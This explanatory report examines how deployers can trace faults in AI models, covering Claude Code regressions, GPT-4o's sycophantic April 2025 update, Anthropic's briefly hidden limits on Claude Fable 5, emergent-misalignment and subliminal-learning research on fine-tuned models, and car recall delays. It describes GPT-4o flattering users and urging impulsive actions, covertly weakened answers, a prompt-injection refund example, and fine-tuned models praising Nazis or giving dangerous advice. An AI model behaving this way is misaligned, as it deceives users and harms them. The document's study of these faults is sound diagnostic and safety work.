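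On 16 April, alongside the new model Opus 4.7, Anthropic added length limits to Claude Code's system prompt: 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had tested the limits internally for several weeks and found no harm. While investigating the complaints, its engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April.

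Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and published its explanation on 23 April. Fortune (2026) reported that by then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit". Anthropic's staff had missed the problems partly because many of them were not using the public version. Two unrelated internal changes also hid the reasoning bug, one of them even when staff tested the public version. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and engineers took more than a week to find its cause. When Anthropic later gave its own models the faulty code and all the related code to review, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

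Customers could have narrowed down the cause by comparing Claude Code with the API, but each fault needed its own test. Sending the same task to the API at high effort would have exposed Claude Code's lower default effort. The reasoning bug would not have shown up in a fresh session, so a tester would have had to leave a session idle for an hour, continue it, and compare the result with the full conversation sent through the API.

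The length limits would have been even harder to detect. Suppose the model normally completes 80 per cent of a set of tasks and the limits reduce this to 77 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester would need to run about 2,900 tasks with each version of the prompt to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

Existing logs can also reveal a change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. This is good evidence that the behaviour changed, but lower effort, lost reasoning or a weaker model could each explain it, so the logs alone could not locate the fault.

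Users on Reddit also pointed out that Claude Code passes some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model, and that users can see this only in detailed logs. A customer could therefore blame Opus for a mistake that Haiku made. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not mention this problem.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect and began restoring the previous version on Monday. On 29 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would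 follow that day (The Decoder, 2025).

This fault came from training. To prepare an update, OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

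OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The fuller account is only an "early assessment" and gives no results from retraining the model without the new ratings signal, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, and both will favour flattery if users approve of it. In a written complaint, someone can explain what is wrong with an answer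 that many people would rate highly.

An outsider would have struggled to trace the flattery to the model's weights. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Its emergency change to the system prompt also reduced the flattery, which could have suggested that the prompt was the cause. The best test would have been to run the old and new versions with identical instructions. OpenAI's rollback only approximated this test, because the company had changed the prompt the night before.

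### How long the faults lasted

| Fault | Where it was | Began | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | Serving software | 5 August 2025 | 4–18 September | 30–44 |
| Claude: corrupted text | Serving software | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude: faulty ranking | Serving software | 25 August 2025 | 4–12 September | 10–18 |
| Claude Code: lower effort | Settings | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
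| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Conversation history | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: length limits | System prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |
| GPT-4o: flattery | Weights | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |

The fault in the weights was one of the quickest to disappear, probably because the update had reached ChatGPT's users within two days and OpenAI could restore the previous version. The misrouting affected fewer than one request in a hundred at first and lasted at least a month. The length limits had a subtle effect, but Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it introduced the limits. Seven faults at two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but how quickly a fault is repaired probably depends more on how many people it affects at once than on which layer it is in.

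### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

The faults in these three episodes were unintended, but in June 2026 Anthropic deliberately weakened some of a model's answers. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model and its safety tests. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves a passage from the card that Anthropic has since replaced. In it, Anthropic said that the model would be less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, and that this would "not be visible to the user".

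Anthropic's possible methods included altering the prompt, adding "steering vectors" to the model's internal calculations to push its output in a chosen direction, and fine-tuning a small set of parameters. Anthropic expected these measures to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, openly redirected the user to a less powerful model.

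Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers objected strongly, and that within a day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the new restriction visible too. The 11 June changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that such requests now go to an Opus model.

The hidden version lasted only a couple of days, and Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card. But a deployer that hadn't read that passage would have had little chance of working out that Anthropic was holding Fable 5 back. Its tests would have shown Fable 5 doing poorly on one kind of task while another company's model did well, and the deployer would naturally have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at the task.

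The case also shows how little a deployer can infer from a general assurance. In its April account of the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic had written, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Anthropic may not regard a restriction on certain requests as degradation, but a customer who receives a deliberately weakened answer probably would. Visibly redirecting the request to another model avoids this problem because the customer can record which model replied.

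### What a deployer can check from outside

Some developers offer dated versions of a model alongside a general name that always points to the latest one. A deployer can request a dated version, which is known as pinning, and test new weights before its customers encounter them. Without pinning, the model may change under the same name, as when General Motors changed an ignition switch but kept its part number.

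Pinning a model version would not have prevented the Claude bugs of August 2025, because the fault was in how Anthropic served the models. Pinning an application can also delay fixes. A customer who stayed on an early April release of Claude Code would have avoided the length limits but still had the reasoning bug.

Running a fixed set of test prompts every day can show when a model's behaviour changed. This would have helped Anthropic in August 2025, when it had many complaints and several recent changes but no clear way to connect them. The shop with the refund assistant should score replies by whether they follow its thirty-day rule rather than by how much customers like them, since GPT-4o's flattering replies scored well on user approval.

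The tests also need to resemble real use, since only a conversation with an hour's pause would have triggered Claude Code's reasoning bug. Other checks are simple, such as looking for Thai characters in English replies. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

Small daily tests can miss rare faults. When 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were going to the wrong servers, a set of 100 separate requests had about a 55 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a single odd answer would have been weak evidence of a fault. In the worst hour, about 16 of the 100 would have been misrouted, which is much easier to notice.

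Running the same prompts on a second platform can separate a serving fault from a fault in the weights, as it did for Kimi K2. Deployers can do this with a closed model if more than one cloud company sells it. In late August 2025, comparing Anthropic's own API with Vertex AI would have been very informative, because Vertex customers had almost none of the problems. A failure on both platforms may still come from the serving software, because platforms can share a bug, as Bedrock and Anthropic's API did.

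A deployer who reads the record of a single serious failure will often pick out the wrong step as the mistake. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives an example in which a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The support agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The error is the decision to refund, although it looks like the next step, where the agent issues the refund. On Who&When, a benchmark for diagnosing such failures, the best method identified the responsible step only about 14 per cent of the time. The paper recommends changing a step and seeing whether the outcome changes.

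Keeta's CARE system uses controlled replay of this kind, and Jiang and colleagues describe the records it requires. For each failure, Keeta collects the whole conversation, the tool results, the instructions and tool definitions in force at the time, and any recent changes to those instructions and definitions. Before using a mistake for training, Keeta resends the exact request to the model with the same settings to see whether the mistake recurs. Keeta does not treat timing alone as proof that a change in the instructions caused a later failure.

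Keeta also hides the model's identity and earlier quality scores from the AI system that judges each conversation. Other deployers could usefully do the same, because a reviewer who knows which version wrote an answer may be too ready to find fault with it when social media is full of claims that the model has got worse.

Keeta can keep its own model unchanged between replays. A deployer of Claude can keep its prompt, documents and tools unchanged, but not Anthropic's servers. Suppose a conversation failed on 30 August 2025 but worked when the deployer replayed it three weeks later. The original failure might have been caused by chance, a bug that Anthropic had since fixed, or something the deployer had since changed. Deployers therefore have good reason to replay a failure promptly and on more than one platform.

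Even then, some cases will remain unresolved, and CARE's "unknown" label is a sensible way to record them. Anthropic could not reproduce the ranking bug on Sonnet 4 despite full access to the model and servers. An unresolved failure can still be worth reporting. Users' complaints about Opus 3 led Anthropic to extend its repair to that model.

Keeta has been replacing the closed model behind its assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with one that it fine-tunes from Google's openly published Gemma 4. The reasons Jiang and colleagues give are cost, speed and a deployer's limited control over a proprietary model's behaviour and update schedule. With its own model, Keeta decides when the weights change, but it also has to find any faults that its fine-tuning introduces.

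## Inherited and new faults in fine-tuned models

If the shop's assistant makes false refund promises after fine-tuning on old staff conversations, two comparisons help to show whether the habit came from the conversations or from the base model. The shop can send the same prompts to the base model as it was before fine-tuning, and it can repeat the fine-tuning on a different base. Both are forms of the swap test, and together they have four possible outcomes:

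| | A second base misbehaves after the same fine-tuning | A second base behaves well after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **The untouched base misbehaves** | Both bases may have the fault, or the data may teach it as well. Testing the second base untouched helps to separate these. | The first base probably brought the fault with it, and the fine-tuning did not remove it. |
| **The untouched base behaves well** | The fine-tuning probably brought out the fault, but the two bases may share a weakness to it. | The fault seems to need both this base and this data, or the training settings affected the two bases differently. |

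The top-right result gives the shop its best reason to report the fault to the base model's developer, but the rates still matter. If the untouched base model makes the false promise in 2 per cent of replays and the fine-tuned model makes it in 20 per cent, the base model already had the tendency, but fine-tuning made it ten times as frequent.

In the bottom row, the base may have contributed to the fault even though it behaved well until the shop fine-tuned it, because some weaknesses show only after fine-tuning. The bottom-right result is the hardest to interpret, since changing either the data or the base would remove the fault.

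The shop can add a third run to the table by fine-tuning the same base model on harmless data that otherwise resembles the suspect data, such as the same customer questions with replies that follow the thirty-day rule. If that model also promises refunds, the staff's generous replies are not the cause, and the shop should examine the fine-tuning process.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 3,202 test items and gave each model the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. Twelve of their thirteen datasets had a matched harmless control. They also tracked coherence, general ability and refusals, because a model that has become confused can look malicious. Across eight open models, they found that fine-tuned models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed.

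### Training on insecure code

The best-studied case belongs in the bottom row of the table. For *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks. In each one, the assistant supplied insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to a later paper by some of the same researchers (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*).

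The original experiment had two control datasets. One, called "secure", paired the same requests with sound code. The other, "educational-insecure", kept the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misbehaviour in the original tests, so neither training on programming tasks nor training on flawed code was enough by itself to cause the problem. It seems to have mattered that the assistant was giving insecure code to someone who had not asked for it.

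The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers found a rate of 20 per cent on eight questions they had picked for their interesting answers, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Dubiński and colleagues report 0 per cent for GPT-4o before fine-tuning.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the comparison on four models with the eight original questions. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behaviour:

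| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

All four models behaved well at first and badly after training on insecure code, which is the bottom-left result. Training on secure code did no harm to the two GPT models, so the insecure content accounts for their whole drop. Qwen3 lost 32 points after training on insecure code and 11 after training on secure code. Its answers became much less coherent in both cases, so part of its low score may reflect incoherence. Without the secure-code control, a fine-tuner would have attributed all 32 points to the insecure code.

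Schreiber and Goldstein trained two versions of each of twelve open models, one on secure code and one on insecure code. The models had 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They counted a model as affected only if the insecure version behaved significantly worse than the secure one. One prompt was the start of a sentence about what the writer would do after a betrayal of trust. The secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it by saying the writer would end the friendship, while the insecure version said the writer would hunt the person down with a gun.

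Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were affected in both training runs. Three other models were affected in one of the two runs, and the remaining seven in neither. The same data can therefore give either result in the bottom row. A fine-tuner who saw the problem in GPT-4o would attribute it to the data after trying DeepSeek-V3.1 as the second base, but to GPT-4o after trying a small Llama model. Fine-tuners therefore need to test several other bases, including some of similar size, since both consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters.

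Training settings matter too. Costa and Vicente trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on the same two datasets with different settings, but had to leave it out of their results because both versions answered most of the questions with code. Only 18 of the insecure version's 240 answers could be scored. Anyone running the second comparison has to check that the new model still answers normally before drawing conclusions from its behaviour.

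Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training and found that the misbehaviour appeared only after the model had nearly mastered the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misbehaviour while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. They could not save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but using a much lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step) removed about three-quarters of its misalignment and kept nearly all of its task performance. On this evidence, a fine-tuner can often prevent the fault without changing the data or the base model.

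### Why the fault belongs to both the data and the base

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the data need not involve code, since wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance had the same effect. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

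The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They built it from GPT-4o's activity on part of its original training text, so that it would capture concepts the model had learned long before the bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning, then artificially raised or lowered these to see which ones changed the model's behaviour.

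The most powerful feature was one the researchers called the "toxic persona". Raising it made the original GPT-4o misbehave without any fine-tuning, and lowering it in the fine-tuned models suppressed the misbehaviour. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation, and they suggest that the bad advice strengthened something already in the base model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this view by extracting a similar structure from a model before any harmful training.

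Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, proposes that training on insecure code wears away a model's earlier alignment training and exposes behaviour that was already there. He compared three versions of a Qwen coding model: the raw pretrained model, the version trained to follow instructions, and that version after training on insecure code. The raw model and the one trained on insecure code both gave a high probability to a harmful answer that the instruction-trained version suppressed. But lost safety training cannot fully explain the broad misalignment that Wang and colleagues produced in a version of GPT-4o, because that version had never had safety training. It misbehaved in a few narrow areas beforehand, scoring 7 per cent on their measure, and much more widely afterwards.

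Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. The closer the prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model behaved on it, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour across twelve combinations of model and dataset. They found no such pattern when they told a model to play an evil character, and they conclude that the fine-tuned models have not switched to an evil persona. They also found that changing the format of the training data while keeping its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as programming tasks, cut misalignment by about half on average.

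These researchers disagree about what the base model contributes, but they all find that part of the cause is already in the model before the harmful training. Someone with open weights can use Li and colleagues' measurement before training starts to see which prompts are most at risk.

The fault therefore comes from both the data and the base model. GPT-4o behaves well without the insecure code, and most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tried behave well even after training on it. Dividing the blame between data and base makes little sense, and it is more useful to ask who can fix the fault. The fine-tuner can clean its data or stop training sooner, but only the developer can make a base model that tolerates bad data better. Whoever is legally responsible, the developer has reason to want the report, since other customers may be training the same base model on equally flawed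 data. The report will be much more useful if it includes the training settings and the result of a control run on harmless data.

### Faults that ordinary test prompts miss

Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Later tests suggest that this repair can be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths ordinary helpful conversation. The model misbehaved less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the usual questions. The rate was 22.3 per cent when a system prompt told the model to write its answer as Python text, which made the questions look like the insecure training data.

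They also trained GPT-4o first entirely on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful examples. With the Python prompt, the rate fell to 0.41 per cent, a large improvement but still above the original model's zero.

The cue can be innocuous. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. Of the resulting model's answers to someone bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to someone bored on a road trip.

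One of the original controls had the same problem. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational-insecure data looked harmless on the standard questions, but misbehaved 7.1 per cent of the time when the question included a similar remark about preparing a class. The secure control's rate stayed near zero. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, so it also depends on the base model.

A clean result in any cell of the table is therefore only as reliable as the prompts used to get it. If the shop's training conversations all began with an order number and a staff greeting, some of its test prompts should begin that way too. Domingues and colleagues remove test items on the same subject as the training data, because they want to know how far misbehaviour spreads. The shop needs those items, however, since its customers will mostly ask about that subject.

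### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Fine-tuners often train on text that another model has written. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that such text can carry a trait that nobody could detect by reading it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then often answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

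Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally passed only when the teacher and student shared a base model. Their explanation is that learning to imitate the teacher's output pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's, and this reproduces the trait only if both started from nearly the same weights.

This can mislead someone using the two comparisons. Suppose the shop generates practice conversations with a version of its own base model that has become too generous with refunds, then removes every conversation that mentions refunds. The fine-tuned assistant might still become more generous. The untouched base model would behave well, and so would a second base model trained on the same conversations. From the table, the shop could wrongly conclude that the trait came from an odd interaction between the conversations and the first base model, when it actually came from the model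 that generated them. The shop would have to test that model as well, so it needs a record of which model produced each batch.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. Nief and colleagues found the effect in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1, and it was fragile where it occurred. Before they trained a Qwen model to prefer wolves, 8.9 per cent of its answers contained the word. After training, the figure was 50.4 per cent with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt.

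They attribute the effect to LoRA, a cheap and common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, Cloud and colleagues also saw it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues say OpenAI does not disclose its method, while Costa and Vicente describe it as training all the weights. If that description is right, LoRA cannot be the full explanation. In any case, many fine-tuners use LoRA.

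### Inherited bias and lost safety training

Before chatbots were common, researchers were already asking where a fine-tuned model's faults come from. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed and colleagues (2022) studied social bias in two text-classification tasks. Reducing bias in the pretrained model did little to make the final classifier fairer, and bias in the fine-tuning data explained the classifier's unequal results better than bias in the pretrained model did. Pretraining still mattered, because simple corrections to the fine-tuning data did not work well when the model was pretrained.

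*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) concluded instead that cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, depend more on pretraining than on fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, three times on each of two instruction datasets and scored the results on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data, although the groups overlapped a good deal. The difference also appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

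In Itzhak and colleagues' study, OLMo scored 0.00 and T5 scored 0.03 before fine-tuning on one measure of belief bias, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. After their original instruction training, they scored 0.53 and 0.39. These scores alone would make the bias look like a new fault, but the overall pattern of biases followed the pretrained model even when the researchers swapped the fine-tuning datasets. They suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out.

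The two studies can both be right, because they looked at different biases in very different kinds of model. Training a classifier on unfair labels directly encourages it to repeat them, whereas general instruction data contains little about how to weigh an argument. The answer probably varies with the fault, so a fine-tuner should test the particular fault it has found.

A fine-tuner can also damage a model's safety training without adding anything harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To*, found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could make a model much more willing to answer dangerous requests. Ordinary harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less severely.

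Later results on harmless fine-tuning vary. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 finding by Rim and colleagues that it raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 per cent in standard "dense" models. Qwen3's loss of 11 points after training on secure code is another example. But the harmless controls that Domingues and colleagues trained showed almost no misalignment. Domingues and colleagues used a learning rate one-twentieth of the one Costa and Vicente used for Qwen3, which may partly explain the difference, although the data and models also differed.

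Fine-tuning on harmless data can also damage a seemingly unrelated skill. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI-written code, fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen coding model on comments from the internet. Both then wrote insecure code more often, but the code worked as well as before or better, so a company that checked only whether it ran would have missed the problem. Toxic comments increased the number of security holes by 34 per cent, more than twice the effect of harmless ones. The fine-tuning is the likely cause, because both base models responded in the same way.

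### How often the trouble is the user's own

All these experiments start with a model that runs properly, but many people who fine-tune or host an open model do not get that far. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined problems that users had reported on the official GitHub pages of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen before late April 2025. Of 5,302 reports, they read the 2,176 that contained words such as "error" or "crash". After removing questions, feature requests, duplicates and cases without a confirmed failure, they had 705. Of these, 150 arose when users were fine-tuning a model and 555 when they were running one. Two people independently classified each report and nearly always agreed.

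Crashes made up 61 per cent of the failures and wrong output 34 per cent. The rest were programs that froze or ran too slowly. The causes were as follows:

| Cause | All failures | Crashes | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, such as incompatible software or too little memory | 320 (45%) | 227 (53%) | 69 (29%) |
| User's settings or misuse of the interface | 181 (26%) | 104 (24%) | 70 (29%) |
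| Bugs in the model's code or text processing | 101 (14%) | 35 (8%) | 63 (26%) |
| Damaged files or numerical problems, mainly from quantization | 83 (12%) | 46 (11%) | 37 (15%) |
| Unknown | 20 (3%) | 19 (4%) | 0 |

The share of failures caused by users depends on what counts as the user's fault. Users' settings and mistakes account for about a quarter of the failures, and they were the main cause during fine-tuning. Including problems with the user's environment raises the share to 71 per cent, but it seems harsh to blame users for incompatible software libraries. For wrong output, the share is 29 per cent without environment problems and 58 per cent with them. Bugs in text processing caused another 17 per cent of the wrong output, mostly through mishandled conversation markers, like the one that went missing for Kimi K2 on vLLM.

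A fine-tuner with a strange result should therefore check its software versions, settings and chat template before paying for a second training run. But the study provides little evidence about behavioural defects. Most of the wrong output was meaningless, repetitive or cut short, or had stray markers in it, and only 15 reports concerned a model that did not follow instructions. None of the categories of cause covers a tendency that a model learned in training, so a false refund promise that came from the weights would not have fitted any of them. People are also more likely to report a crash, which they cannot miss, than a fluent but wrong answer.

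## How long supplier defects take to reach a car recall

The AI cases are too few to show how much time companies lose while they work out whose fault a defect is. Car recalls offer better evidence, because US carmakers must send the government a dated history of each safety defect they recall. Researchers have used these histories to measure the delay.

### How the regulator hears of a defect

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards, but manufacturers certify their own cars and the agency does not approve them before sale. It depends on reports about cars already on the road. Damavandi and Astvansh's *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* describes how NHTSA staff score owners' complaints from 1 to 5, according to how much harm the defect could do and whether a driver could detect it. A score of 5 is grounds for a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA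 formally asks the manufacturer for information. For lower-scoring complaints, staff gather more evidence first.

NHTSA has too few staff to pursue every complaint. Opening an investigation too soon can waste their time or push a manufacturer into a premature recall, while waiting leaves people in cars that may be unsafe.

Manufacturers also send the agency "early warning" data every quarter. A large carmaker reports claims of death and injury, and totals of property damage claims, complaints, warranty claims and field reports (accounts of problems from dealers and others who deal with the vehicles). The data can be months old when they arrive. Under the timetable in NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting*, a carmaker that received a death claim on 2 January 2026 had until 3 June to report it.

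The deadline runs from the claim rather than the crash, which can add years. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025) mentions a fatal trailer crash in 2017 that led to a lawsuit about 27 months later. In the same review, the agency confirmed a report from a member of the public that one trailer maker had failed to send required data for several quarters.

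| What a manufacturer sends | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report of a safety defect | 5 working days after determining that the defect affects safety |
| Notice of a recall abroad | 5 days after the decision |
| Copies of notices to dealers and owners | 5 working days after the end of the month |
| Death and injury claims; totals of complaints and warranty claims | About 60 days after the end of the quarter |
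| Copies of field reports | About 75 days after the end of the quarter |

Most part makers report much less to NHTSA than carmakers do. Makers of tyres and child seats must report more, but a fuel pump company's early warning reports cover only incidents involving deaths. Suppose that company receives warranty returns from five carmakers. It may be the only one that can see all five sets, but its quarterly report would leave them out, and NHTSA would have to find any pattern in the carmakers' separate totals.

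### Who has to report a faulty part

The rules for a confirmed defect are stricter. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) makes the carmaker responsible for a safety defect in any original part. If only one carmaker used the part, a report from either the carmaker or the part maker covers both. If several used it, the part maker has to report the defect and name every manufacturer that bought the part, and each carmaker has to report its own vehicles. NHTSA should therefore learn of a shared defect even if the carmakers never speak to one another.

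Three reports from 2023 seem to show this working. NHTSA's (2026) list of large recalls includes one by Hyundai for 1,649,478 vehicles, one by Kia for 1,730,192, and one by the supplier Mando America for 3,372,743 items. Mando filed its report ten days after Hyundai and seven days after Kia. Its total is within 7,000 of the two carmakers' combined total, so all three reports probably concern the same part.

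The five-day deadline starts only once the manufacturer or NHTSA has determined that the defect affects safety. A carmaker could spend three years deciding whether it had a safety defect and still meet the deadline by filing its report four days after the decision. The report would still show the three years, because its chronology has to list the events that led to the decision and when the company received warranty claims and other evidence.

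### Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers

Congress created the early warning system after the treads of Firestone tyres separated on Ford Explorers, many of which then rolled over. Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres in August 2000. Each company had only part of the evidence. Firestone had the warranty and injury claims for its tyres, while Ford knew how the Explorer behaved and had already replaced Firestone tyres in several other countries. Ford blamed the tyres, and Firestone blamed the Explorer's design and the low tyre pressure Ford recommended.

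The resulting law, the TREAD Act of November 2000, grew out of concern in Congress about NHTSA's oversight, according to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *NHTSA Has Options to Improve the Safety Defect Recall Process* (2011). The act gave NHTSA power to demand early notice of possible defects. It also required manufacturers to report foreign recalls, a duty that would have covered Ford's replacements abroad.

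The system gives NHTSA data from both the supplier and the carmaker. If they disagree, NHTSA still has to work out whether the defect is in the part or the vehicle, or wait for the companies to do so.

### Ni and Huang's comparison of supplier and carmaker defects

In *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry*, Ni and Huang (2018) studied recall reports from the six largest carmakers selling passenger cars in the United States between 2000 and 2012. For each recall, they measured the time from the first report of a suspected defect to the official announcement. This time was longer for recalls attributed to suppliers than for those attributed to the carmakers themselves.

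The researchers used event history analysis, which medical researchers also use to study survival. It estimates how likely a defect is to reach a recall in each period, given that it has not reached one yet. Analysts often express the difference between two groups as a hazard ratio. In an invented example, 4 per cent of carmakers' own unresolved defects and 3 per cent of suppliers' unresolved defects reach a recall each month, so the hazard ratio is 3/4, or 0.75. At those rates, half of the carmakers' defects would reach a recall within about 17 months, and half of the suppliers' within about 23.

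Ni and Huang regard a recall investigation as problem solving, and their other results fit this view. The time from discovery to recall was longer when the first report came from outside the carmaker. An owner can usually describe only what the car did, whereas the carmaker's engineers may have the failed part to examine.

Design flaws also took longer than manufacturing flaws to reach a recall. When a factory makes one bad batch, engineers can compare a bad part with a good one, but a design flaw is in every copy, so they have no good part to compare. A behavioural defect in a base model's weights is more like a design flaw, because every copy of the model has it.

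Recalls that covered more car models took longer too. Carmakers that had carried out more recalls were faster, which suggests that companies learn to investigate defects, or at least to run the recall process.

A deployer's complaint about a base model often has all the features that Ni and Huang associate with delay: it comes from outside the developer, and the defect is in a supplier's component, resembles a design flaw and affects many products. Investigations may therefore be slow, but this isn't a firm prediction, because a developer can change a model on its own servers without recalling millions of cars.

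### Three ways to measure the delay

*The Recall Decision Exposed* (Astvansh, Ball and Josefy, 2022) turns the written chronologies into a larger data set, covering 2,120 recalls by 27 carmakers from 2009 to 2018. For each recall, the data set records when the carmaker became aware of the defect, when it decided on a recall, what happened in between and whether a supplier was involved. Other researchers can use it to check Ni and Huang's result on more companies and more recent recalls.

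A senior NHTSA official told the researchers that the agency did not have this information in a form it could analyse. Carmakers had been sending the dates for years, but as text in separate documents. Collecting reports is evidently not enough to show which companies or kinds of defect are slow to reach a recall.

*Management of Product Recall in the Automobile Industry* (Jia, 2024) instead measured the time between the first owner complaint to NHTSA and the recall. Across 991 recalls between 1993 and 2019, the average was about 1,096 days, or three years. About a fifth of the recalls took more than 2,000 days, so the average may be well above the typical delay.

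| Source | Recalls | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and Huang | Six carmakers, 2000–2012 | First report of a suspected defect, from inside or outside | Official announcement |
| Astvansh, Ball and Josefy | 2,120 recalls, 27 carmakers, 2009–2018 | Carmaker becomes aware of the defect | Carmaker decides on a recall |
| Jia | 991 recalls, 1993–2019 | First matching complaint to NHTSA | NHTSA receives the recall report |

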